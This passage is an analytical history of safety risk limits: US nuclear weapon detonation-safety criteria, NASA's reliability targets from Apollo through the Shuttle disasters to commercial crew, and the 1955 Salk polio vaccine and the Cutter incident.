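- In normal storage and operation, the chance that component malfunctions cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million for each accident.

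Walske and the laboratories arrived at the figure of one in a billion through discussion. Across 10,000 weapons, the national risk is then 1 in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk". The account contains no estimate of how many people an explosion would kill. The 1957 analysts had at least tried to connect their limits to harm, whereas Walske's group seems to have looked for a number that politicians could defend.

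The national figure was also less reliable than it looked. It would triple for the roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons the United States had in the late 1960s, and it left out accidents. Ten accidents, each involving one weapon that only just met the limit, would add another 1 in 100,000 to the risk. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, and some involved several weapons. The total risk therefore depended partly on how often bombers crashed, which Walske's criteria did not limit.

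The limit of one in a billion for component failures in stored weapons was ten times stricter than the limit the analysts had recommended for most weapons in 1957. But the criteria covered only component malfunctions, and those analysts had guessed that human error was the larger danger. Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that the new standards should not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. Weaver described essentially the same criteria as still in force in 2014, long after the assumptions behind them had become outdated. By then the stockpile was a fraction of its former size.

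### One-point safety

Nuclear weapons contain ordinary explosives as well as nuclear material. If a crash or fire sets off the ordinary explosives, safety engineers expect the detonation to begin at a single point. The military defined a weapon as one-point safe if such a detonation would release no more nuclear energy than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The smallest explosions in the 1957 table were at least 50,000 times larger, so the rule effectively prohibited any nuclear explosion, and a test could check whether a weapon met it.

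The rule became much stricter in 1968. A 1963 version set the four-pound limit without giving a probability, though designers generally understood the requirement to be one in a million. According to Stevens, they could reach that figure by multiplying a 1 in 1,000 chance that the detonation would begin at a particular point by a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that it would then exceed four pounds. A letter of 3 April 1968 ruled this out by requiring that, if a detonation began at any one point, the chance of exceeding four pounds be no more than one in a million. For a weapon that had depended on the multiplication, the new requirement was a thousand times stricter. Wolfgang treats the four-pound limit as part of the Walske criteria, but Stevens, who was at Sandia at the time, describes it as a separate rule with its own letter.

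Some early weapons were less safe than their designers had believed. In 1957 Stevens joined the team developing the XW-35, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. The project had the highest national priority, but by early 1958 the government had cancelled it because full-scale nuclear tests had revealed safety problems. Los Alamos later calculated that some bombs of a type in service since 1949 had not been one-point safe either. Crews inserted the nuclear material into those bombs only after take-off, which limited the danger.

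### Making an untestable limit usable

Testing can't practically show that a weapon's risk of accidental detonation is below one in a million. Engineers would need about three million trials without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence. Wolfgang notes that even a smaller test programme would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the laboratories would ever make.

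The accident record was even less help. Having 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is compatible with a risk as high as 9% per accident, and many of the 32 had not involved a complete weapon. The count also does not distinguish accidents that came close to a nuclear explosion from those that did not. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. In a later memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. Weaver quotes Jones's judgement that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

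Sandia could not solve the problem by calculation. Stevens, who ran its nuclear safety department from 1968, saw military contractors claim probabilities smaller than one in a billion for events on which no data could exist. As with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning was probably far larger than the calculated risk. Stevens's staff tried to list every way an electrical system could fail dangerously. To avoid using secret information, they modelled an imaginary electric stove and called the project HOTPOINT. Using Sandia's fastest scientific computer, they found too many possible failures for anyone to examine.

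Stevens therefore decided that Sandia's new approach to safety should not depend on probabilistic arguments. It is hard to predict everything a complicated device will do in a fire, but easier to build a few parts whose behaviour follows from well-understood physics and check that they behave as predicted. He wanted engineers to put the safety parts on a table, state what each would do in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

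By the early 1970s this work had produced three principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation.
- **Incompatibility:** the signal that readies the weapon is unlike anything an accident is likely to produce.
- **Inoperability:** in a severe accident, something essential to detonation stops working before the barriers fail.

Wolfgang compares the last of these to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube must melt long before the heat damages the metal around it.

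The one-in-a-million limit stayed in force, and engineers now met it by combining safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents can together meet the limit if their failures are unrelated. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the claim for each safeguard. But if a fire that defeats one safeguard has a 10% chance of defeating the other, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. At Goldsboro, one event had overcome three mechanisms. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as systems become more complex. Engineers can therefore test much of the evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, but they still have to argue that the safeguards fail independently.

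### The weapons that missed the new standard

Walske's criteria applied to future weapons, and thousands of older ones stayed in service. Sandia's experiments soon showed that electrical parts like those in the older weapons could behave unpredictably in a fire. In February 1974, Sandia's senior managers heard a proposal to refit older bombs carried by aircraft. Stevens reports that two vice presidents opposed it, arguing that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

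Another vice president, Glenn Fowler, put the concern in writing that November. He urged the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon and, until then, to keep them on alert aircraft only when national security absolutely required it. The response was mostly delay, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained Stevens's history through a freedom of information request. When Sandia showed senior officials parts that had been through fires and crashes, some reacted angrily. Sandia's staff kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

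Officials had some reasons to wait. No American weapon had ever had an accidental nuclear detonation, refits were expensive, and an extra safety device could stop a weapon from working when the military needed it. But a few more years would have added little risk only if the old weapons were nearly as safe as their designers once thought, and Sandia's experiments had undermined that belief. Replacement was slow. Weaver says almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some change to meet the new safety principles fully, and most of the improvement came one type at a time, as the military retired or modernised old weapons.

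The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. Its warhead was already well into development when Walske wrote the 1968 letter. Sandia warned the Energy Department about the missile again in 1988, and officials at the department and the Pentagon then exchanged letters that Stevens describes as evasive. The Pentagon official who drew up the terms of the eventual safety study insisted on numerical estimates of the risk, although the Energy Department had long held that nobody could predict the hardware's behaviour well enough to calculate them. The study still found the missile's safety inadequate.

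By the time the study came out in July 1990, *The Washington Post* had reported the dispute, and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had temporarily taken the missile off alert bombers. Cheney made the ban permanent in December. More than 22 years after Walske issued the criteria, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety system.

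## NASA's risk targets from Apollo to commercial crew flights

Carl Walske's group settled on one in a billion by discussing what people in authority could accept. NASA, the American space agency, seems to have chosen its limit for the Apollo moon landings even more casually. In the early 1960s, when only a handful of people had been in space, engineers asked two senior managers how safe the new spacecraft had to be. According to *Perils of space*, a popular history, Walt Williams, the director of the earlier Mercury programme, wanted the chance of an astronaut's death to be one in a million. The engineers found this absurd but were too polite to laugh. Even airline passengers were not that safe, and trying to reach that level would have delayed the programme by years. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Manned Spacecraft Center, then suggested "three nines", a 99.9% chance of survival, and the engineers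 accepted it.

If the story is accurate, Apollo's risk tolerance was a guess at what engineers could achieve, and nobody worked out how many deaths would be acceptable. NASA had less need to do so than the nuclear weapons laboratories did, because a moon mission mainly endangered three volunteers who knew the risk.

### Apollo's targets on paper

By 1965, Apollo's formal specification included the targets. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists them as a 0.90 probability of a successful landing mission and a 0.999 probability of crew safety. The crew safety target was higher because astronauts could abandon a failing mission and still get home.

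A contractor building one rocket stage needs a target for that stage, so NASA divided the mission target among the parts. If a mission succeeds only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its chance of success is the product of the separate chances:

P(mission succeeds) = P(part 1 works) × P(part 2 works) × … × P(part 6 works)

| Part | Goal in the specification | Value implied by the contracts |
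|---|---|---|
| Rocket, first stage | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Rocket, second stage | 0.95 | 0.916 |
| Rocket, third stage | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Rocket guidance unit | 0.99 | 0.992 |
| Command and service module | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lunar module | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| Whole mission | 0.80 | 0.73 |

NASA calculated the 0.73. The 0.80 comes from multiplying the goals in the specification. Those goals were inconsistent, because even if every part had exactly met its goal, the mission would have had twice the permitted chance of failure. The contracts also implied a crew safety figure of 0.96, or a 1 in 25 chance of losing the crew, which is 40 times the target. All of these numbers describe what NASA had asked its contractors to deliver, not how the hardware would perform.

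Other calculations gave Apollo far worse odds. The team that worked out its overall design estimated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, which for crews of three means about one success in 11 attempts. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* also describes a full risk assessment, usually attributed to the contractor General Electric, that put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

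NASA's own technical guide, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives a vaguer account. It says that a calculation "of some sort" gave an unacceptably low probability, which discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until 1986. Both accounts were written decades after the events. In the 1965 status report, NASA was still multiplying probabilities and promising predictions for the next quarter, so it may have abandoned the practice more gradually than the anecdote suggests.

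The 5% figure was badly wrong for the spacecraft that eventually flew. Seven missions set out to land on the moon, six succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million. Jones argues that the early pessimism contributed to this record by making everyone on the programme obsessive about reliability.

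The record fits the contract figures much better. With a 73% chance of success per mission, at least six of seven missions would succeed about 40% of the time. With a 1 in 25 chance of losing each crew, all seven crews would return about 75% of the time. Apollo's record therefore can't show whether NASA met its crew safety target or missed it by a factor of 40.

### What NASA used in place of estimates

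NASA relied on careful design instead. Its policy was that no single failure should kill the crew or even force them to abandon the mission. Designers kept the parts simple and duplicated many of them, so that a second could take over if one failed. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme after 1967, credits testing above all for the spacecraft's reliability.

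Engineers used failure modes and effects analysis to find the dangerous single failures. For each component, they listed the ways it could fail and traced what each failure would do to the vehicle. A valve might stick open, stick closed or leak, and only one of these might be fatal. The engineers then redesigned the part, added a backup, or put it on a list of critical items for special attention. For an early uncrewed test flight, NASA listed ten such items for each main part of the vehicle. Half concerned propulsion, and half of those were valves or related parts.

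This method shows engineers what to fix without requiring a failure rate that nobody knows, but it covers only failures that somebody thinks of. In January 1967, a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material. Joseph Shea, the programme manager, had earlier dismissed the danger, saying there would be no fire unless there was a spark or the astronauts brought cigarettes aboard. Rice's *Apollo Experience Report* explains that after the fire, NASA put all its spacecraft safety work under one office and introduced formal, documented hazard analyses.

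Looking at failures one at a time can also miss combinations of them. Before Apollo 13 flew, a test at too high a voltage welded an oxygen tank's safety switches shut. The tank overheated during a later operation, which damaged the insulation on its wiring, and a short circuit in flight caused an explosion. The crew survived by sheltering in the lunar module. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that the ability to find such chains of nearly harmless events is one of the main advantages of the quantitative methods NASA had given up.

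NASA's last safeguard was to test the spacecraft in stages, so that each crew faced only a few new dangers at once. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 took it around the moon, Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing. The steps were still large. Apollo 8 was only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, and two engines had shut down early on the second. To show from flights alone that the risk to the crew was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss.

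One hazard, the possibility that astronauts would bring back living microbes from the moon, could not be approached in small steps. Most scientists thought the moon was lifeless, but nobody could calculate the chance that they were wrong, or the harm if they were. NASA isolated the first landing crews for three weeks and built a laboratory in Houston where technicians handled moon rocks in sealed cabinets. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) found that this containment was much weaker than the public believed. The Apollo 11 capsule was opened to the air while it floated in the Pacific, and leaks in the laboratory exposed about two dozen workers, who then had to go into quarantine. Officials had known that containment would probably fail. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14. Because the moon was sterile, the absence of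 an outbreak does not show whether the precautions would have worked.

### One in 100,000 or one in 100

NASA distrusted numerical risk estimates for the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, as it had for Apollo, but it dropped some of Apollo's precautions. Apollo's crew sat on top of the rocket, with an escape system that could pull them clear, while the Shuttle's crew sat beside the fuel tank and boosters and, after the first few flights, had no means of escape during launch. NASA also put a crew on the Shuttle's first flight into space.

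NASA did need some estimates, because the Shuttle was to launch a space probe powered by plutonium. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes how it got them. A contractor found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA replaced this with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected that the change had no quantitative justification and put the rate at around 1 in 100. NASA's own analysis then gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed a Shuttle.

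On 28 January 1986, a booster seal failed on the Shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

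Feynman preferred to start from the history of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 launches, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might lower this to 1 in 50, and very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it below 1 in 100. Feynman thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA replied that the history of uncrewed rockets did not apply, because on a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

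The main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, gave rise to a similar spread of estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure due to the engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Not all the engineers were pessimists, then. The manufacturer's figure was 33 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall.

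Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. They were clearly improving, but it was reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one failure in 250,000 seconds is a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so Feynman took 1 in 500 as the lowest risk anyone could assume for the whole vehicle, before adding the risk from problems engineers already knew about.

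### Mistaking survival for a safety margin

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them. In the worst case that NASA discussed, the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

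Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the designers did not understand how the joint was behaving, and nobody could predict how much worse the erosion might get.

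NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had fitted it to data without understanding the physical process. Some measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve, and others were half. If the model predicted erosion a third of the way through a ring's radius, that scatter alone made two thirds plausible. Challenger's last launch was also much colder than any before it, which made the rings less able to seal.

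The same drift happened with the engines, which had an explicit rule. At first, NASA followed a civil aviation practice under which an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. The new limit dropped the factor of two and let engines run for as long as it had taken a crack to appear. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds, so the true safety factor was below 1. Finally, some officials argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Each step had a plausible argument behind it and allowed the next flight to go ahead on schedule.

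A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, after 24 safe ones:

| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

Suppose someone had thought the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 equally likely to be right before the first flight. After 24 safe flights, that person should have given the managers' estimate only a 56% chance of being right. The signs of damage on the recovered boosters were much better evidence, and they favored the engineers' estimate.

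The reason NASA went wrong is less clear. The commission stressed poor communication and managers who bypassed safety procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, at first thought the same but later concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Each time they formally accepted some O-ring damage, they came to see it as normal, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". On this view, following NASA's procedures more strictly would not have saved Challenger, because the procedures had come to permit the damage.

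Jones traces the disaster further back, to the decision to stop calculating risk during Apollo. A proper estimate in the 1970s might well have led designers to keep an escape system. But the lack of a calculation seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Calculating risk helps little if an organisation can overrule an unwelcome result, and NASA replaced a booster estimate of 1 in 40 that was based on real launches.

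### How dangerous the early flights were

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two crews died. Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had again come to accept it.

Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been. With only two accidents, the record alone is compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

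An average also doesn't show how the risk changed. After 30 years of flights, NASA analysts used their latest risk model, which included what they had learned from both accidents, to estimate the Shuttle's risk at different points in its history. Hamlin and colleagues' *Shuttle Risk Progression* puts the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at about 1 in 12 on the first flight, about 1 in 10 around the time of Challenger, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

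So the managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10,000. The engineers, whom most retellings treat as having been right, had underestimated it by a factor of about ten. Feynman's conclusion that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" was also too optimistic. All of them based their estimates on the failures they knew about. The reconstruction may also contain errors, but it is consistent with what happened. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, there was a 27% chance of losing no more than one of the first 25 flights.

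By this reconstruction, the Shuttle's risk fell mainly in steps, after each accident had shown engineers what to fix, rather than steadily with practice. It was no lower around the time of Challenger than it had been on the first flight. About a dozen years after the first launch, and well after the Challenger accident, NASA's formal risk assessments still made the Shuttle look several times safer than the later reconstruction did.

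### The 1 in 270 requirement

When NASA planned to pay private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it had a long record from the space shuttle, whereas Apollo's managers had no such record. In 2004, after the Columbia accident, NASA's Astronaut Office had asked for a tenfold reduction in the risk of dying during launch, to 1 in 1,000 or better. The requirement for commercial vehicles was less ambitious, allowing up to a 1 in 270 chance per mission of an accident that killed or seriously injured a crew member.

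The commercial crew limit of 1 in 270 is a third of the Shuttle's final risk of 1 in 90. The ratio suggests, but does not prove, that NASA started from the Shuttle's risk and asked for a clear improvement. A Shuttle flight usually lasted about two weeks, whereas the new limit applied to a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. A capsule docked to the station for seven months is exposed to meteoroids and debris for far longer, so the requirement was stricter than a factor of three implies.

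NASA also set separate limits for the most dangerous phases, 1 in 500 for the ascent and 1 in 500 for the return. Ed Mango, who ran the programme, gave these figures in a 2011 interview quoted in Boing Boing's *requirements to be a space tax* (2011). He did not want a company to argue that an excellent rocket excused a weaker heat shield. A vehicle that only just met both limits would have a combined risk of 1 in 250, even without counting the risk in orbit, so a company had to do better in at least one phase to meet the 1 in 270 requirement.

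NASA chose SpaceX and Boeing, but for years neither could show that it met the requirement. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that in May 2017, with test flights due within a year, NASA's independent safety panel praised the companies' progress but said they still fell short. One panel member called the estimate the programme's "number one safety-related concern". *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements* reports that by the time the test flights were a few months away, both companies believed they had met the requirement.

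The US Government Accountability Office (2018), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* that officials in different parts of NASA assessed the risk figure in different ways, which could give different results. Whether the target was met, and how much risk NASA was accepting, could therefore depend on which office presented the assessment. A precise limit is of little use unless the method for checking it is also specified.

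Loss-of-crew figures were harder to trust for new vehicles. The Shuttle's 1 in 90 described a mature vehicle after three decades of flights and two disasters, while the companies' figures were predictions for capsules that had never carried anyone. The Shuttle's own predictions had been least reliable at that stage. If the companies' figures were too optimistic by a factor of ten, as the Shuttle engineers' estimate had been, a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would actually be 1 in 27. In remarks reported by The Space Review, one speaker said the loss-of-crew figure was good for comparing designs but not for measuring absolute risk, and admitted to having no better method.

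A SpaceX accident soon showed how a risk model can miss a hazard. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon capsule that had returned from the station a month earlier exploded during a ground test of its escape engines. Investigators concluded that liquid oxidiser had leaked into the wrong pipe and slammed into a titanium valve, which caught fire. SpaceX had not expected titanium to burn in those conditions, so no estimate could have included this failure. The company redesigned the system. Before the first crewed flight in May 2020, NASA put the risk at 1 in 276, just inside the limit. SpaceX brought home all of its first 19 crews, which is encouraging, but a vehicle with a true risk of 1 in 30 would have the same record about half the time.

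Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew to the station in June 2024, after NASA certified it as ready to fly. On the way, helium leaked from the propulsion system and several thrusters failed. The capsule still docked safely, and most of the thrusters later worked again. NASA had once treated O-rings that eroded but held as proof of a safety margin. This time, engineers could not be sure how the thrusters would behave on the return, so managers kept the two astronauts on the station and brought Starliner back empty. It landed without trouble in September.

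## The 1955 polio vaccine: a pioneer's safety procedure in other manufacturers' hands

In April 1955, the US government licensed six drug companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by a procedure that Salk had developed in a university laboratory. It released much of their vaccine after checking only their paperwork, and within two weeks some of the vaccine was giving children polio. NASA, by contrast, spent years checking whether two companies met the safety requirement it had written for its commercial capsules.

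Polio is a viral disease that usually causes mild illness or none, but sometimes paralyses or kills. Salk made his vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. The treatment had to last long enough to kill all the virus, but not so long that the vaccine no longer prompted the body to make antibodies. A small first dose, the usual precaution with a new drug, protects much less against live virus, because the virus can multiply in the body. Salk therefore needed to know when the last particle was dead.

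Salk's choice of virus strains made mistakes more dangerous. He used three, one for each type of polio. According to Quillette's *‘It works! It works! It works!’* (2021), one of them, Mahoney, was 10,000 times more likely than any other strain to reach the brain and spinal cord after an injection into muscle. Mahoney also took the longest to kill.

### The straight line

Technicians grew the virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered the fluid and kept it with formaldehyde at 37°C. Salk measured the surviving virus at intervals and found that it fell by a constant factor. In Quillette's simplified example, a dose of about one cubic centimetre (cc) starts with a million live particles. After 12 hours it has 100,000, after 24 hours 10,000, and after three days just one. As a formula:

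live particles per dose after *t* days = 1,000,000 × 10⁻²ᵗ

On a logarithmic scale, these points form a straight line. After about three days, an ordinary sample contained too little virus to measure, so Salk extended the line. By this projection, six days of treatment should leave one live particle in a million doses, and nine days one in a trillion. *Formaldehyde treatment and safety testing of experimental poliomyelitis vaccines* (Salk, Krech and colleagues, 1954) recommended treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement, a margin that it said "guarantees absolute safety".

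The line had some support from chemistry. If every particle has the same chance of reacting with formaldehyde in any given hour, the number of survivors does fall by a constant factor. But this requires the formaldehyde to reach all the particles equally well. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, showed what could happen if it did not. Suppose that one particle in 100 million sits inside a scrap of kidney cell, where the formaldehyde can't get at it. (They put the shielded fraction at one in a million, but the curve they describe implies one in 100 million.) Applied to the example above, this gives:

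| Days of treatment | Live particles, straight line | Live particles, some shielded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 per dose | 1,000,000 per dose |
| 1 | 10,000 per dose | 10,000 per dose |
| 3 | 1 per dose | 1.01 per dose |
| 6 | 1 in a million doses | 1 in 100 doses |
| 9 | 1 in a trillion doses | 1 in 100 doses |

The difference between the two vaccines grows from 1% after three days of treatment, which nobody could have detected, to a factor of ten billion after nine days. Further treatment does not affect the shielded virus.

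Cornfield and colleagues, statisticians at the National Institutes of Health, then looked at what had happened in practice. One manufacturer had made 104 single-strain components for five successive lots of vaccine, and 12 still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete. The statisticians fitted curves to those 12 and to 17 of the components that had passed. Of the 29 curves, 26 bent away from the straight line in the dangerous direction. By 50 hours, there was typically more than five times as much live virus as a straight line would have predicted. The curves for the failed components looked no different from the others, so even a careful manufacturer could not have used the early measurements to tell which components were safe.

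### Why the safety tests missed live virus

The other protection was to test the finished vaccine, by adding samples to cultures of living cells or injecting them into monkeys. If live particles are scattered at random, and the test detects any particle in the sample, then:

chance of missing the virus = e⁻ᵐᵛ

Here *m* is the number of live particles per cc and *v* is the volume tested.

| Contamination | 50 cc tested | 500 cc tested | 1,500 cc tested |
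|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 doses | 61% missed | 0.7% missed | almost none missed |
| 1 in 1,000 doses | 95% missed | 61% missed | 22% missed |
| 1 in 10,000 doses | 99.5% missed | 95% missed | 86% missed |

A vaccine lot with one live virus particle per 10,000 doses would nearly always pass a 500 cc test. If 400,000 children received vaccine contaminated at that rate, about 40 of them would get live virus.

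Real tests could be less sensitive than the formula suggests. Electron microscope pictures suggested that only one in 30 to 60 poliovirus particles started an infection in cell culture. Cornfield and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that formaldehyde hardened the protein around some particles, so the virus could not infect the cultured cells but enzymes in a child's body might later free it. There was no evidence for or against this. But most people who catch polio never become paralysed, so one particle would rarely paralyse a child. The test only had to be at least as sensitive as a child, and nobody could check that directly.

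### The extra checks in the 1954 trial

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for a huge trial of the vaccine in 1954. The US Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) says that the Foundation's advisers postponed the trial by four weeks after some early lots failed testing. Of the first six lots that the government laboratory tested, two contained live virus, and two more lots had failed the manufacturers' own tests. During the delay, the advisers reviewed tests on new batches, which were all negative, and Salk injected about 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area with commercially made vaccine.

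Every lot used in the trial had to pass tests in the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories. To reduce variation, the Foundation used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis, although three other companies had made lots that passed.

According to PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago*, manufacturers also had to produce 11 batches in a row without live virus. A run like this is evidence about the whole production process, not just one batch. A company whose batches fail a third of the time has about a 1% chance of 11 clean results in a row. At a 12% failure rate, the chance is about 25%, so the rule could catch a bad process but not reliably a mediocre one.

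The organisers may not have applied the rule strictly. Cornfield and colleagues found that the trial used two lots the manufacturer had made between lots that tested positive. Specialists later re-examined the slides and decided the positive results had been mistaken. The statisticians thought this explained why no harm followed, but that it did not justify the decision to use the lots.

About 420,000 children received the vaccine, and investigators found no case of polio that it had caused. That was strong evidence that the vaccine was safe when two experienced companies made it and it had passed tests in three laboratories.

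### What changed in April 1955

On 12 April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed all six manufacturers the same day. It released 13 lots almost immediately, four of them from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California.

| Check | 1954 trial | April 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies allowed to supply vaccine | 2 | 6 |
| Tests for live virus | Three laboratories tested every lot | Manufacturers tested every lot; the government ran cell-culture tests on about half |
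| Run of safe batches | 11, by one account | No effective check |
| Failed batches | Advisers reviewed failures | Manufacturers did not have to report them |

Vaccines were normally released based on the manufacturer's records, but these records covered only the lots that a company wanted to sell. PharmaLive reports that Cutter's staff simply threw away batches they suspected of containing live virus.

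Cornfield and colleagues give an example of why the discarded batches mattered. Suppose that every lot from a factory contains one live particle per litre. With a 500 cc test, 39% of the lots fail and 61% pass, though all are equally contaminated. An inspector would know from the failures that something was wrong, but would see no sign of it if shown only the lots that passed.

### The Cutter incident

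On 25 April the government heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. On 27 April the surgeon general asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. On 7 May the surgeon general recommended suspending all polio vaccination.

The pattern of illness strongly suggested that the vaccine was the cause. Public Health Service investigators found that paralysis had begun in the injected limb in 43 of 55 Cutter cases with complete records, compared with one of ten cases among recipients of Lilly's vaccine. Among children vaccinated with Cutter's product at school clinics, they counted 35 cases when they would have expected about five.

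Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases associated with Cutter's vaccine by late October: 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. Of these people, 158 were paralysed and 11 died. Other published figures differ widely, mostly because they measure different things:

- **Cases.** The 1955 count left out vaccinated people who fell ill more than 50 days after the injection and relatives who fell ill after more than 65. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, put the total at over 250.
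- **Paralysis and deaths.** *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 people severely paralysed and ten dead. Offit, in *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case*, gives 200 permanently paralysed and ten dead, and adds 70,000 mild illnesses, nearly all of which must be an estimate because doctors reported only a few hundred cases.
- **Doses.** Roughly 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine, but AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history by an association of immunologists, says that 120,000 doses contained live virus. That is close to the 124,000 doses from Cutter's two worst production batches in the tables of Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*. It probably describes doses from contaminated batches, and many of those doses may have had no live particle in them.
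- **Exposure.** Adding 100,000 household contacts to the 120,000 recipients gives 220,000 people exposed. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* turns this into 220,000 infections, which is a much stronger claim.

### A bad procedure or a bad factory?

Two families sued Cutter, and the trial became a dispute between scientists about who was to blame. Time's *Cutter in Court* reports that Salk still believed inactivation followed a straight line. Salk could make safe vaccine every time and thought the manufacturers could have done so too, which implied that Cutter had made a mistake. Wendell Stanley, a Nobel-winning virologist, had often seen inactivation depart from the line, in the laboratory and in large vaccine factories, and called the old tests "grossly inadequate".

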